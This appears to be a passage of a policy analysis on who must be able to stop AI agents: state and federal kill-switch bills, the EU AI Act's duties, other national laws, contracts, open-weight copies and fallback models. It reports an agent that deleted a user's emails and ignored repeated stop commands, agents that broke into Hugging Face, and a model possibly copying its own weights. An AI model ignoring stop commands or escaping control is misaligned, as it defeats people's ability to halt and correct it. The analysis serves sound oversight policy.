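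*Right to Compute Moves Forward in Other States* (2026), an article from the free-market Mackinac Center urging Michigan to copy Montana, does not reflect the amendment. It still lists a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review among the law's requirements, but the enacted text contains neither. However, the article counts the mechanism among the "critical requirements for operating safely," which suggests that an advocate of light regulation can accept a deployer-level stop.

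Other states have followed the weaker version. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, as a House committee reported it, would require anyone operating an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy. The policy must conform to a recognised standard, which makes the bill a little stricter than Montana's act, but the bill doesn't require a means of stopping the system. It exempts systems that only carry out decisions a person has already made. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which supports the bill, defended it by saying that "critical-infrastructure systems must still follow recognized safety standards." The Mackinac Center reports that a South Carolina bill introduced in January 2026 also appears to follow the Montana law.

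National groups supported New Hampshire's bill. Jake Morabito of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which publishes a template of the act for states to adopt, told legislators that the state could still monitor risk management at critical infrastructure facilities. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told them that the bill let the state act to ensure "safety in critical infrastructure controlled by AI." The bill did not pass, and the legislature sent it to interim study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

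These supporters want deployers to be responsible for safety and the state to intervene only where it can show a need. Of the texts, only Zolnikov's first draft requires deployers to be able to stop an AI system, so deployers in the American states have so far been free to choose whether to have a failsafe. The EU AI Act is stricter and requires deployers to suspend risky systems.

### A model the deployer can't inspect

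A deployer can see what its agent does but not why. Staufer and colleagues write that on platforms such as Breeze, the deployer "cannot inspect underlying model behavior." If the payment agent approves a forged invoice, the bank can't inspect the model to learn whether a general weakness or an odd phrase in that document caused the error.

In an emergency, a deployer can stop an AI system without knowing why it is misbehaving, because a payment limit or a revoked key works whatever the cause. Not knowing the cause is a bigger problem when the deployer has to decide whether to restart. The bank can correct its own instructions and test the agent on old invoices, but if the fault lies in the model, the agent may pass that test and fail again on the next unusual document.

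Nine of the thirty agents in the index explicitly let customers choose among models from several developers. A bank using one of these agents could switch to another developer's model and keep paying suppliers while the first developer investigated a fault. The choice is narrow, though, because almost all of the thirty agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The bank would also have to test its instructions on the second model beforehand, because that model might have unknown faults of its own.

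Deployers may also know little about the controls in the software they buy. The index found a documented way to pause or stop twenty of the thirty agents. Four others work autonomously but have no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for automating office work. On some business platforms, deployers can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A bank that ran its payment and customer-service agents on such a platform could not use the vendor's control to stop only one of them.

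Browser agents raise a similar difficulty. After a user describes a task, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use carry it out on websites, and Staufer and colleagues found that the user can't easily step in until the task is finished. Twelve of the thirty agents either don't monitor usage or only notify customers when they reach their limit. A deployer that wanted an automatic limit on one of these would have to count the agent's actions itself.

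The index covers public documentation up to the end of 2025, and its researchers did not test the agents. Vendors may have stop controls that they haven't documented or have added since. But a night-shift engineer can't use a control that nobody has described, and a documented one may still fail, as the AWS customer with the runaway agent reported.

Larger companies can try to fill these gaps by contract. Bhargava says some already ask vendors for provisions resembling a kill switch, because they know they don't control the outside systems they rely on. She sums up their thinking as "I need to be able to make it stop." She also doubts how much deployers can do alone. Companies could shut software down themselves when it ran on their own machines, but much of it now runs on someone else's, and companies that only use a product with a model inside it lack the technical means to access the model.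 For that reason, she expects the federal bill's burden to stay with developers.

Her doubt applies most strongly to stopping the model or a vendor's program. It applies less to revoking credentials, because the deployer usually grants the agent access to the deployer's accounts. A dental practice can't halt its booking agent on the vendor's servers, but it can change its calendar password, provided someone there knows the agent uses it. The practice probably can't persuade a large vendor to include a way to stop the agent in its standard contract.

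### How many companies are ready

The best independent evidence on readiness comes from a poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and related fields. ISACA asked more than 3,400 of these professionals how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Thirty-two per cent thought they could do it within an hour, 7% said it would take longer, and 56% did not know. Among European respondents, 21% said they could halt a system within half an hour and 59% did not know. Even in an hour, the bank's faulty agent could make 960 payments if no limit stopped it.

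ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Respondents also disagreed about who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused serious harm: 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know.

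These figures measure what individuals know. An auditor may not know how to stop an agent that an engineer at the same company could stop, so the 56% may not all work for companies that lack a way to stop one. ISACA also sells training and credentials in AI risk, so it benefits when companies feel unprepared. Even so, the respondents work in the fields where this knowledge should be most common. If an auditor, a security manager and a privacy officer don't know whether the company has a shutdown procedure, the clerk who first sees the duplicate payments is unlikely to know either.

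Supporters of a developer duty can cite the poll as a reason not to rely on deployers. But it can equally support a duty like the one in Zolnikov's draft, since a company that has to test its fallback every year will soon find out if nobody knows how to stop the agent. Neither conclusion follows from the figures alone, because most of these organisations have not been required to have a procedure.

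### An agent that ignored its user

Skill and a working stop are still not enough if the person in charge can't reach the stop in time. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was running on a Mac mini desktop computer. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how she had first tried it on a small "toy" set of emails, with instructions to check with her before acting. She then gave it her whole inbox.

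That safeguard failed because the inbox was too large. When an exchange grows too long for a model, the agent program may summarize the earlier part, a step called context compaction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent lost her instruction to seek approval during this step. It went ahead and deleted emails, and repeated commands to stop had no effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the Mac mini and ended the program there.

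Accounts of the damage differ. The database describes an attempt to delete her emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the organisation's incident monitor, reports that hundreds were lost. All the accounts rest on Yue's own posts. She was also an individual managing her own inbox, without the on-call staff or payment limits that a bank would have.

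Both of the safeguards that failed her were messages to the model. She had written the approval rule as an instruction, although the program could have been set to refuse any deletion she hadn't confirmed. The control that worked was in another room, but it bypassed the model, and she could use it without any action by a developer.

Yue called her error a "rookie mistake," and a company could repeat it on a larger scale. A bank might test its payment agent on fifty invoices with an engineer beside the server, then run it on fifty thousand while that engineer is asleep at home. A useful drill would use the full volume of invoices and start with a phone call at two in the morning, to test whether the engineer can revoke the payment key from home.

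## The case for dividing the duty

Neither the bank nor the developer can shut down everything alone, so supporters of a divided duty want each company to keep a working way to shut down the part it controls. They also want the law to set out how the companies act together when one shutdown isn't enough.

OpenAI published an early version of this idea in 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed seven practices for agents, including limiting the actions an agent can take, monitoring it automatically and making sure that someone can interrupt it. Its abstract stresses the need to agree on baseline responsibilities for each party in an agent's life cycle. In one example, an agent makes a mistaken purchase. The deployer could have prevented this by requiring explicit approval before the agent acted, or the user could have prevented it by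 not letting the agent buy things at all. The practices were non-binding suggestions.

A second stop is useful because the first may fail. If one fault makes two hundred banks overpay, about ten of them might fail to stop their agents within an hour. A developer with a 90% chance of blocking the faulty requests in that hour would reduce the expected number still overpaying from about ten to one. That is an average, since the block either protects every bank or, one time in ten, fails and leaves about ten overpaying. The 90% also assumes that the developer knows about the fault, so the second stop adds nothing if the developer relies on the banks to report it and none does.

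### A duty at every place of control

Perez has turned the idea into a legal proposal. He would require the companies that control the six places where someone can interrupt an agent to maintain the ability to stop it there, and to do so when ordered. His finding that agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means of stopping gives some support to the first duty. However, the finding rests on thirty cases against five, and they include vehicles and robots as well as software agents, so it provides little evidence about office agents in particular.

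Since no company controls all six places, Perez would also require an interruption plan before deployment, binding on every company needed to stop the system. For the payment agent, that would mean at least the bank, the developer and the cloud host. Under such a plan, the bank might revoke the key first, the host would then save the program's working records before ending it, and the developer would keep someone on call who can block a pattern of requests. Perez cites three narrower examples, China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services, California's vetoed SB 1047 and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI, each of which calls for a plan that one company writes for its own system. Microsoft's standard also calls for stating how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint, which every company in a joint plan would need to state too.

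Perez's example of coordination without a binding duty is Conficker, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008. Containing it required antivirus companies, service providers and the registries that manage internet domain names to work together, which they did through a voluntary group convened by ICANN, the body that coordinates those names. A participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do." The companies did cooperate, but any member could have left at the worst moment.

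A developer with thousands of business customers can't negotiate a separate binding plan with each one. It would probably offer a standard plan, and most customers would accept it as they accept other terms of service. The bank might get a telephone number and a response time, but the developer would decide most of what the plan contained.

Dividing the power to stop also gives a fraudster more people to impersonate. Someone posing as the bank's engineer could call the cloud host and halt supplier payments on the last day of the month. Perez would therefore have the recipient of a stop command check who sent it and whether that person has the authority to order that particular stop. These checks, and the means of carrying out the stop, should work independently of the agent. The bank's agent handles email from suppliers, so if the host confirmed stop requests by writing to a mailbox the agent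 managed, the agent might file the message before an engineer saw it.

The plan must cover restarting too. Suppose the developer blocks the bank's requests at two in the morning, corrects the model and lifts the block at six. The bank's program has been retrying all night, so it resumes within seconds. The clerks are still working out which invoices it paid, and it pays some of them again. To prevent this, the developer must confirm that it has fixed the model, and the bank must confirm that its ledger is in order. The program should stay off until someone at the bank turns it on.

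No law or standard in Perez's survey specifies who may restart a halted system, or on what evidence. Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 in stages in the summer of 2026, after the government had validated its fix, but no statute required the validation or the staged return. Perez wants emergency government orders to expire after a short period unless the agency shows a fresh need. He also wants them to state the conditions for restarting and who can certify that those conditions are met. He would have such orders apply to cloud hosts, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The AI Kill Switch Act would authorise orders only to the companies that operate the technology, and it sets no time limit or conditions for restarting.

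### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act already gives different companies different duties for stopping an AI system, although most of those duties do not apply yet. It divides them mainly between the deployer and the provider. The provider is the company legally responsible for the system, and it may not have trained the model inside it.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it stoppable. The people the deployer assigns to oversee the system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. *Article 14 Human Oversight* allows part of this work to pass to the deployer, because the provider can either build an oversight measure into the system, where that is technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to put in place. For example, a vendor that can't reach a bank's ledger could require in its instructions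 that the bank reconcile the ledger after every halt.

The deployer shares the duty to use the stop. Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices unsafe products. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider first, then the authorities.

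Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must also immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. This duty doesn't cover a system that meets every requirement but still does harm. Article 82 covers that case by having the national authority require the company concerned to remove the risk.

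Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can serve many different uses, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is formally a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the duties on providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before those duties would have begun. According to its recitals, the reasons were delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The table shows the dates for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those that help decide who gets a job. For AI that is high-risk as part of a regulated product,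 such as a medical device, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028.

| Article | Who must act | What the Act requires or allows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Make the system stoppable in a safe state | 2 December 2027 |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| 25 | Old and new providers, and suppliers | Take over the provider's duties, or help the company that has them | 2 December 2027 |
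| 26 | Deployer | Suspend use on reason to see a risk | 2 December 2027 |
| 79 and 82 | National authority | Require a company to correct or withdraw a system, or to remove a risk | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | Commission, then the model's developer | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

The last two rows follow from Article 113, which sets 2 August 2026 as the starting date for everything it doesn't list as an exception. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, noted after the final vote that the full enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, would still begin on that date. National authorities formally have their powers, but the high-risk system requirements they would enforce don't apply yet.

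For the next year, EU law has a power over developers but no working requirement that deployers suspend a high-risk system. Even that power relies on a capability that the article doesn't require developers to build. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further. Perez reports that its signatories commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, though each developer decides for itself whether they are. The code includes people losing the ability to shut down a model as one of those risks.

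Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market or into service before the starting date, the Act's rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that began using a high-risk agent in November 2027 could still be running it in 2029 with no duty under Articles 14, 20 or 26. It is unclear whether replacing the model with a newer version would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

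### The payment agent under the Act

Paying suppliers is probably not a high-risk use under the Act, which addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights more than a company's losses. But suppose the bank's agent is high-risk, its duplicate payments count as the relevant kind of risk, and the postponed duties already apply.

The duties then depend on which company is the provider. The definition of a provider quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* includes any company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. The bank wrote its agent program and uses it under its own name, so it would be both provider and deployer, even though it didn't train the model. If it bought a finished supplier-payment agent from a vendor, the vendor would be the provider.

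The role of provider can also pass from one company to another. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's guide to the amended text, a company becomes the provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the bank used a general office assistant to pay suppliers, it would replace the vendor as that system's provider under the third rule.

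| | The bank writes the agent | The bank buys an agent sold for this use | The bank adapts a general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Bank | Vendor | Bank |
| Must make it stoppable | Bank | Vendor | Bank |
| Must suspend use | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Must be told of the risk | National authority | Vendor or distributor, and national authority | National authority |
| What the responsible company can't do | Correct a fault in the model | Clear the bank's payment queue, if the vendor has no access to it | Add a stop to a program the vendor runs |

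The bank is best placed when it wrote the agent itself. It controls the program, the credentials and the payment limits, so it can make the agent stoppable and suspend it without asking anyone. The only duty it can't fully meet is correcting the system, because it can't retrain the model. Article 20 allows for this by letting a provider disable a system it can't bring into line with the Act.

When a bank buys an agent, the vendor must supply a stop that leaves the system in a safe state, but the payments awaiting settlement are in the bank's own systems. The bank must suspend use of it, and can do so by revoking the agent's payment key even if the vendor's stop button fails. If both did their part, the agent would probably stop properly, but the Act doesn't require either of them to confirm to the other that the agent has stopped.

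The mismatch is worst for the adapted assistant. The bank must now ensure that a program running on the vendor's servers can come to a halt in a safe state, but only the vendor can change that program. Perez criticises the Act for letting the duty pass to the company less able to stop the system, while the company that still runs it owes only help. The July amendments specify what that help includes, which the AI Act Service Desk lists as technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The list does not include a working stop or a promise to use one at the bank's request.

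The vendor doesn't even have to cooperate with the bank or hand over documents if it has clearly specified that its assistant is not to become a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of service might be enough. The bank would then have the provider's full set of duties and no right under this rule to the vendor's help. That result is easier to defend because the bank would have ignored a clear warning, but it wouldn't make the agent any easier to stop.

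### Who tells the developer

Neither Article 20 nor Article 26 names the developer of the underlying model among the companies to be told in any of these arrangements. If two hundred banks wrote their own agents and the same fault made all the agents overpay, each bank would have to suspend its own use and inform its national authority. The developer, which could stop the overpayments everywhere at once, might learn of them from its own monitoring, a customer's complaint or a regulator. Perez describes the Act's rules as a chain of notifications that sets the order in which parties are told but not the order in which they act. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities range from two to fifteen days, which suits an investigation better than an emergency.

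Supervision has a similar gap. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most companies that use them. If one company or corporate group supplies both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office generally supervises the system's provider too, but the bank would remain under national supervision. A national authority that wanted action against a system supplied this way could ask the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. The Office could answer sooner, and the Commission could act against the model under Article 93 in the meantime, but the rules set no deadline short enough for an agent that makes sixteen payments a minute.

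The Act's most promising remedy is the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The article originally covered suppliers of tools, services and components, and the July amendments added suppliers of AI models. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* reported during the negotiations that officials wanted to include the developers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches, and the final text does both.

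A bank that is the provider could use this rule to ask the developer for an emergency contact and a way to block one faulty pattern of requests, arguing that Article 14 obliges it to offer a reliable stop. The developer could reply that the bank can already stop its own agent and needs nothing more to comply. Perez notes that the article does not specify what the companies owe each other when someone must stop the system, and the amendments did not add this. Regulators could settle this in guidance before the duty begins.

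### Stop duties in other countries

Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Of these, only the European act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four concern stopping a service or a customer's use of it. Most of the remaining thirty-three instruments don't mention a halt, and the rest only recommend or promise one. For instance, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include commitments to delay or withhold a model, but no procedure for halting one that is already running. None of the forty provides for a halt at several places at once.

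The count of seven depends on Perez's rules. He included orders to end a legal violation if obeying them might require a company to stop providing its system, but left out measures that suspend a single user. A stricter rule would give a lower count. His survey also doesn't cover every country. Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so its framework for agentic AI, published this year, is only guidance.

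Perez considers Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, to divide the duty more completely than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. A state agency can also require a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the companies to fail in their duties.

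Vietnam's rule is close to the reverse of the European arrangement. The developer would have to act against the faulty payment agent, while the bank would have no express duty to suspend its own use, even though it could revoke the payment key in a minute. The Vietnamese rule is better suited than the European one to a fault shared by many banks, because the developer can correct the model, but worse suited to a fault in one bank's instructions. The Vietnamese duty also begins when a serious incident occurs, whereas a European deployer must act once it has reason to think there is a risk. Financial companies that were already running an AI system when the Vietnamese law took effect have until September 2027 to comply, although the authorities can suspend a system sooner if they find a risk of serious harm.

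Korean law requires companies to obey a stop order but does not require them to have the means to carry it out. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, user or service provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt the means of doing so. A company that ignored the recommendation might have no shutdown mechanism to activate, and could try to argue that this was good cause. The law also does not specify whether an agency should approach the bank or the developer first. Duplicate payments would not justify a request, because they do not endanger anyone's life or body.

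Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, makes companies responsible for managing risks and responding to safety accidents, and requires human oversight of high-impact AI. It doesn't expressly require a means of stopping a system. It refers to the older law's emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research on how to implement it.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, contains the most closely matched pair of duties in Perez's survey. It requires certain AI content generators to be able to mark their output as machine-made. If a company that licenses out such a system learns that a customer has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the customer must then stop using the system. State and local lawyers can sue a customer that carries on. A 96-hour deadline would be too long for the payment agent, which could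 make more than 92,000 payments in that time at its faulty rate, but the same division of duties could work with a shorter deadline.

### Stop clauses in contracts

Where no law divides the duty, companies can divide it by contract. Nikki Bhargava of Reed Smith told TechTarget that customers who ask vendors for stop clauses are not waiting for legislation, which sometimes sets only a minimum. She said large companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on AI features in software they already use. A bank can't plan how to stop an agent it doesn't know it has, so a stop clause should also require the vendor to give notice before adding an agent.

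A promise to "stop the system on request" would leave most of the important questions open. If the vendor took four hours to respond, the faulty agent could make 3,840 more payments, unless the bank's own limit caught them. The clause needs a response time that applies at night, a list of people who may make the request, and a way for the vendor to check their identity. It should say whether the vendor will stop only the payment agent or everything the bank runs on the vendor's platform. It should also require the vendor to confirm that the agent has stopped, keep the agent's records, and leave it off until the bank agrees to a restart.

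Contracts can sometimes keep the legal duty with the company that is able to shut the system down. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a bank that only puts its own name on a vendor's high-risk agent would normally become the provider, but the two can agree to divide the obligations differently. The article has no such provision for a bank that substantially modifies the agent, or that gives a high-risk purpose to an agent that wasn't high-risk before. In those cases a contract could still require the vendor to help, but the bank would remain responsible to the regulator.

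A contract between a bank and its vendor doesn't bind the developer whose model the vendor uses. The vendor can promise to halt its own program at any hour, but it can promise to have the model corrected or withdrawn only if its contract with the developer gives it that right. Each company in the chain would need a matching clause in its contract with the next, and a small vendor may have too little influence over a large developer to get one.

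Courts may also struggle to decide who was at fault when a stop came too late. When asked about a company that trains a vendor's model further on its own data and then causes harm, Bhargava called it "a tough one," because someone has to show how the model, the data and the company's own controls each contributed. Contracts can allocate liability in advance, but the parties still need evidence of what happened. If the bank and the vendor both record when they sent or received a stop request and when they acted on it, they can at least tell whose part of the stop was late.

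## Whether a developer's stop reaches every copy

A developer can stop a model only on machines the developer controls, or through companies willing to act for it. How many copies it can stop depends on how each customer gets the model. Suppose that the two hundred banks with the misread invoices all use the same model, and that its developer sells access to it, installs it for a few customers and has published its weights.

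| How the bank gets the model | Banks | What the developer can still switch off | How the developer can tell it worked | Who must do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | 120 | All answers from the model | Its own request logs | The bank, which clears queued payments |
| Another company's cloud | 50 | Nothing directly, but it can ask the host to act | The host's records and test calls | The host, which refuses the bank's calls |
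| The bank's isolated servers | 10 | Updates, and any licence that needs renewal | The bank's word or a site visit | The bank, which stops the model itself |
| Downloaded weights | 20 | Further downloads from its own page | It can't | The bank, or the host that rents it machines |

The developer can cut off 120 banks on its own and 170 with the cloud company's help. The last 30 have to stop their own copies.

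### The developer's own service

The developer can quickly refuse every request on its own service and soon tell from its logs whether the model is still answering. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 after the government's demand in June 2026, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

The developer also runs copies of the model for its own staff and tests, often in several data centres, and shutting off the public service may leave those copies running. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so cutting off customer access would not have stopped them.

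Stopping one customer is less certain than stopping all of them. A fraudster whose account the developer suspends can open another under a new name, or buy access through a reseller. Someone, or the model itself, might also copy the weights to an outside machine without permission. The developer would have no more control over that copy than over a download, and might not know it existed. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, lists a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario.

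### Another company's cloud

AWS sells models from several developers through its Bedrock service. According to its data protection documentation, AWS copies each developer's model into accounts that AWS operates. The developer can't enter those accounts or see customers' requests and the model's answers. This protects the bank's data, but it also means the developer can't identify the bank's payment agent or block requests that contain the faulty invoice layout.

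The host can see which account is calling and refuse it, but may not know what is wrong with the model. To block only the faulty pattern, the developer would have to write a filter and AWS would have to install it. Withdrawing the model from everyone is simpler, because the developer only needs to tell AWS to do it. How fast AWS would act in an emergency depends on its contract with the developer, which the bank doesn't see.

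The developer also has to find out whether the host has finished shutting the model down. The developer can open an ordinary customer account and send a test request to each region where AWS offers the model. If every request fails, new calls from that account are no longer getting through, but a large customer with reserved capacity might still be getting answers, and the developer would need AWS's records to find out.

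The AI Kill Switch Act deals with this problem for government orders. A company that receives an order must confirm to the Department of Homeland Security that it has complied, and the department must then verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The bill requires no such check when a developer stops a model on its own initiative. If the cloud company earns enough from the model for the bill to cover it, the duty to maintain a stop would at least rest with the company that can carry it out.

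### Isolated servers

Some customers want to run a developer's model with no connection to the developer. Google, for example, sells its Gemini models on equipment that can run in a customer's building, cut off from Google and the internet. Buyers include governments and firms with secret or heavily regulated data. Some also want protection from a supplier or foreign government that might switch the model off, and a University of Surrey paper recommends local deployment for that reason.

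A command sent over the internet can't reach a server that isn't connected to it. The developer can withhold updates and support, but the installed version keeps working. The developer could instead build in an expiry date, so that the model stops unless the customer installs a new licence file each month. This would be a slow way to stop the model, because if the developer withdrew it on the second day of a thirty-day licence, the customer's copy could run for another four weeks.

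Because the developer has no logs from an isolated site, it would have to accept the bank's word that the model was off or send someone to check. The bank therefore needs a way to stop the model as well as the agent program, a control most deployers don't have. It also needs a reliable way to receive warnings, because computers in a sealed server room can't load notices from the developer's website. Someone at the bank has to read the notices elsewhere and have the authority to act on them.

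### Why nobody can recall a download

A model's weights are files of numbers. Once the bank has downloaded them, it can run the model on its own machines with software that the developer neither supplies nor sees. The developer can take down its download page, withdraw the licence and publish a corrected version, but none of this changes the files on the bank's disks or the copies that other people have posted elsewhere. A bank with a legal department might stop using the model if the licence were withdrawn, but someone who had stolen the weights would not.

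A developer might try to build the stop into the download, either by adding a check to the software that runs the model or by training the model to refuse certain work. A user could delete the check, run the weights with different software, or retrain the model to do the work it was trained to refuse. Ansari finds that such retraining, called fine-tuning, removes the enforcement measures inside a model, although controls on an outside platform can survive it. Those controls help only if the model runs on a platform managed by someone other than the user.

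The developer can't even warn everyone who runs a downloaded copy. It may know how many times people downloaded the files from its own page, but not which of them used the model or who received a copy afterwards. If twenty banks run downloaded copies and each has a 95% chance of stopping its agent within an hour, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will still be overpaying after an hour. The developer could step in for banks on its own service, but not for these twenty.

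Open-weight models are good enough for this to matter. As of late 2026, the best of them, most of which come from Chinese developers, are only some months behind the best models on public sale. An agent that matches invoices with purchase orders doesn't need the best model, so a bank could choose an open one for cost or privacy. People planning fraud or cyberattacks can choose one because nobody can cut them off. TJ Marlin, whose company Guardrail Technologies sells AI security software, supports the federal bill in principle. But he says in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that it "controls providers, not crime", because criminals can run open or foreign copies beyond the reach of any US order.

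Large models are still hard for people to run on their own machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, and a home graphics card with 32 gigabytes would hold about 3% of it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that releasing weights is therefore not the same as spreading a capability widely. Running such a model at scale takes specialised machines that cost more than most people can pay. These machines are usually in large clusters, whose owners can switch them off.

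This works less well for smaller models. Developers can compress a model to half a byte per parameter, so a model with thirty billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on the same home card. Ansari lists such compression among the reasons why control over cloud computing covers less than it used to. A host can stop a large downloaded model running on rented machines, but when a small one runs on an office computer, only the computer's owner can stop it.

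### The open-weight objection to SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", drew strong opposition from people who build and study open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill's kill switch would devastate the open-source community because developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might later delete. Jeremy Howard, a developer of open-source AI software, objected more broadly that year in *What Policy Makers Need to Know About AI*, arguing that laws should regulate the deployment of AI systems, not the release of models, because people who publish a model can't ensure the safety of everything others build with it.

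Li worried that people who download a model might lose it, while Howard worried that those who release one might have to guarantee something they can't deliver. A developer legally required to shut down every copy could comply only by never releasing a copy, so the requirement would have effectively banned open release.

The bill that reached Governor Newsom addressed both objections by defining a full shutdown to cover a model and its derivatives only where they were "controlled by a developer." A copy on a stranger's server is not under the developer's control, so the developer would not have needed a way to stop it. The bill also gave nobody the power to delete a downloader's files. The critics' strongest complaint about the shutdown duty did not apply to the final text, although they had other objections to the bill's rules on safety and liability.

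The answer leaves a gap, because once the weights are public, no one is required to be able to stop the copies that others download. The developer would have to maintain a shutdown only for copies on its own servers, even if others had downloaded thousands more. It could even reduce its duty by publishing its weights and closing its own service. SB 1047 would have filled part of the gap with a separate duty on operators of large computing clusters, which would have covered a downloaded model on a large rented cluster but not one on the bank's own servers.

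Once a developer releases an open-weight model, only the deployer and its host can shut down the copy they run. To cover copies the developer can't stop, the law would have to put a duty on whoever runs them. It can also require the developer to test the model carefully before release, since that is the developer's last chance to act.

### A developer that only releases weights

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses open-weight models indirectly, through its definition of a covered entity. A laboratory might, for example, spend $200 million on computing to train a model, publish the weights for free, and earn $5 million a year advising companies on how to use them.

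The model is a covered technology because it cost more than $100 million to develop. The laboratory probably operates it too, since its researchers run it in their own offices. But to be a covered entity under the bill, the laboratory must also make the technology available "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism." With an interface or a hosted service, the model stays on the provider's machines and customers send it requests. A download gives customers the model itself, so it is probably not a similar mechanism, though the bill doesn't say so. The laboratory clearly fails the last test, which is $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, so it would have no shutdown duty unless the Department of Homeland Security changed the definition in one of its yearly updates.

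The duty could still fall on other companies that use the model:

- A cloud company that hosts the model and earns $600 million a year from it would be covered, and would have to be able to stop its own copies.
- A cloud company that only rents out machines, on which a bank installs the model itself, probably wouldn't be covered, because it neither operates the model nor offers it to anyone.
- The bank wouldn't be covered either if it used the model only for its own payments.

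In the last two cases, the same copy is running and could be making the same duplicate payments, and the bill does not require anyone to be able to stop it.

The federal bill would also cover a company that publishes a model's weights and earns $500 million from hosting the model. The company would have to be able to "stop inference of a covered technology of such covered entity." California's SB 1047 limited this duty to models under the developer's control, but the federal bill doesn't, unless the words "of such covered entity" have that effect. On a broad reading, the company would need to stop every downloaded copy, which is impossible, and could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for failing. Congress probably doesn't intend this, and could remove the doubt by borrowing SB 1047's wording.

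### Switching to another model

Even if a developer can stop every copy of its model, an agent that uses the model may keep running on a different one. An agent program's choice of model is just a setting, made up of an address, a model name and a key. Many companies list a second model so that their work can continue if the first is unavailable, for example during a cloud outage.

Suppose the developer rejects the bank's requests to its model. The bank's program gets an error, switches to the next model on its list and sends it the exchange so far. The new model outputs an instruction for the next payment, and the program makes the payment with the same key as before. The interruption might last a second or two.

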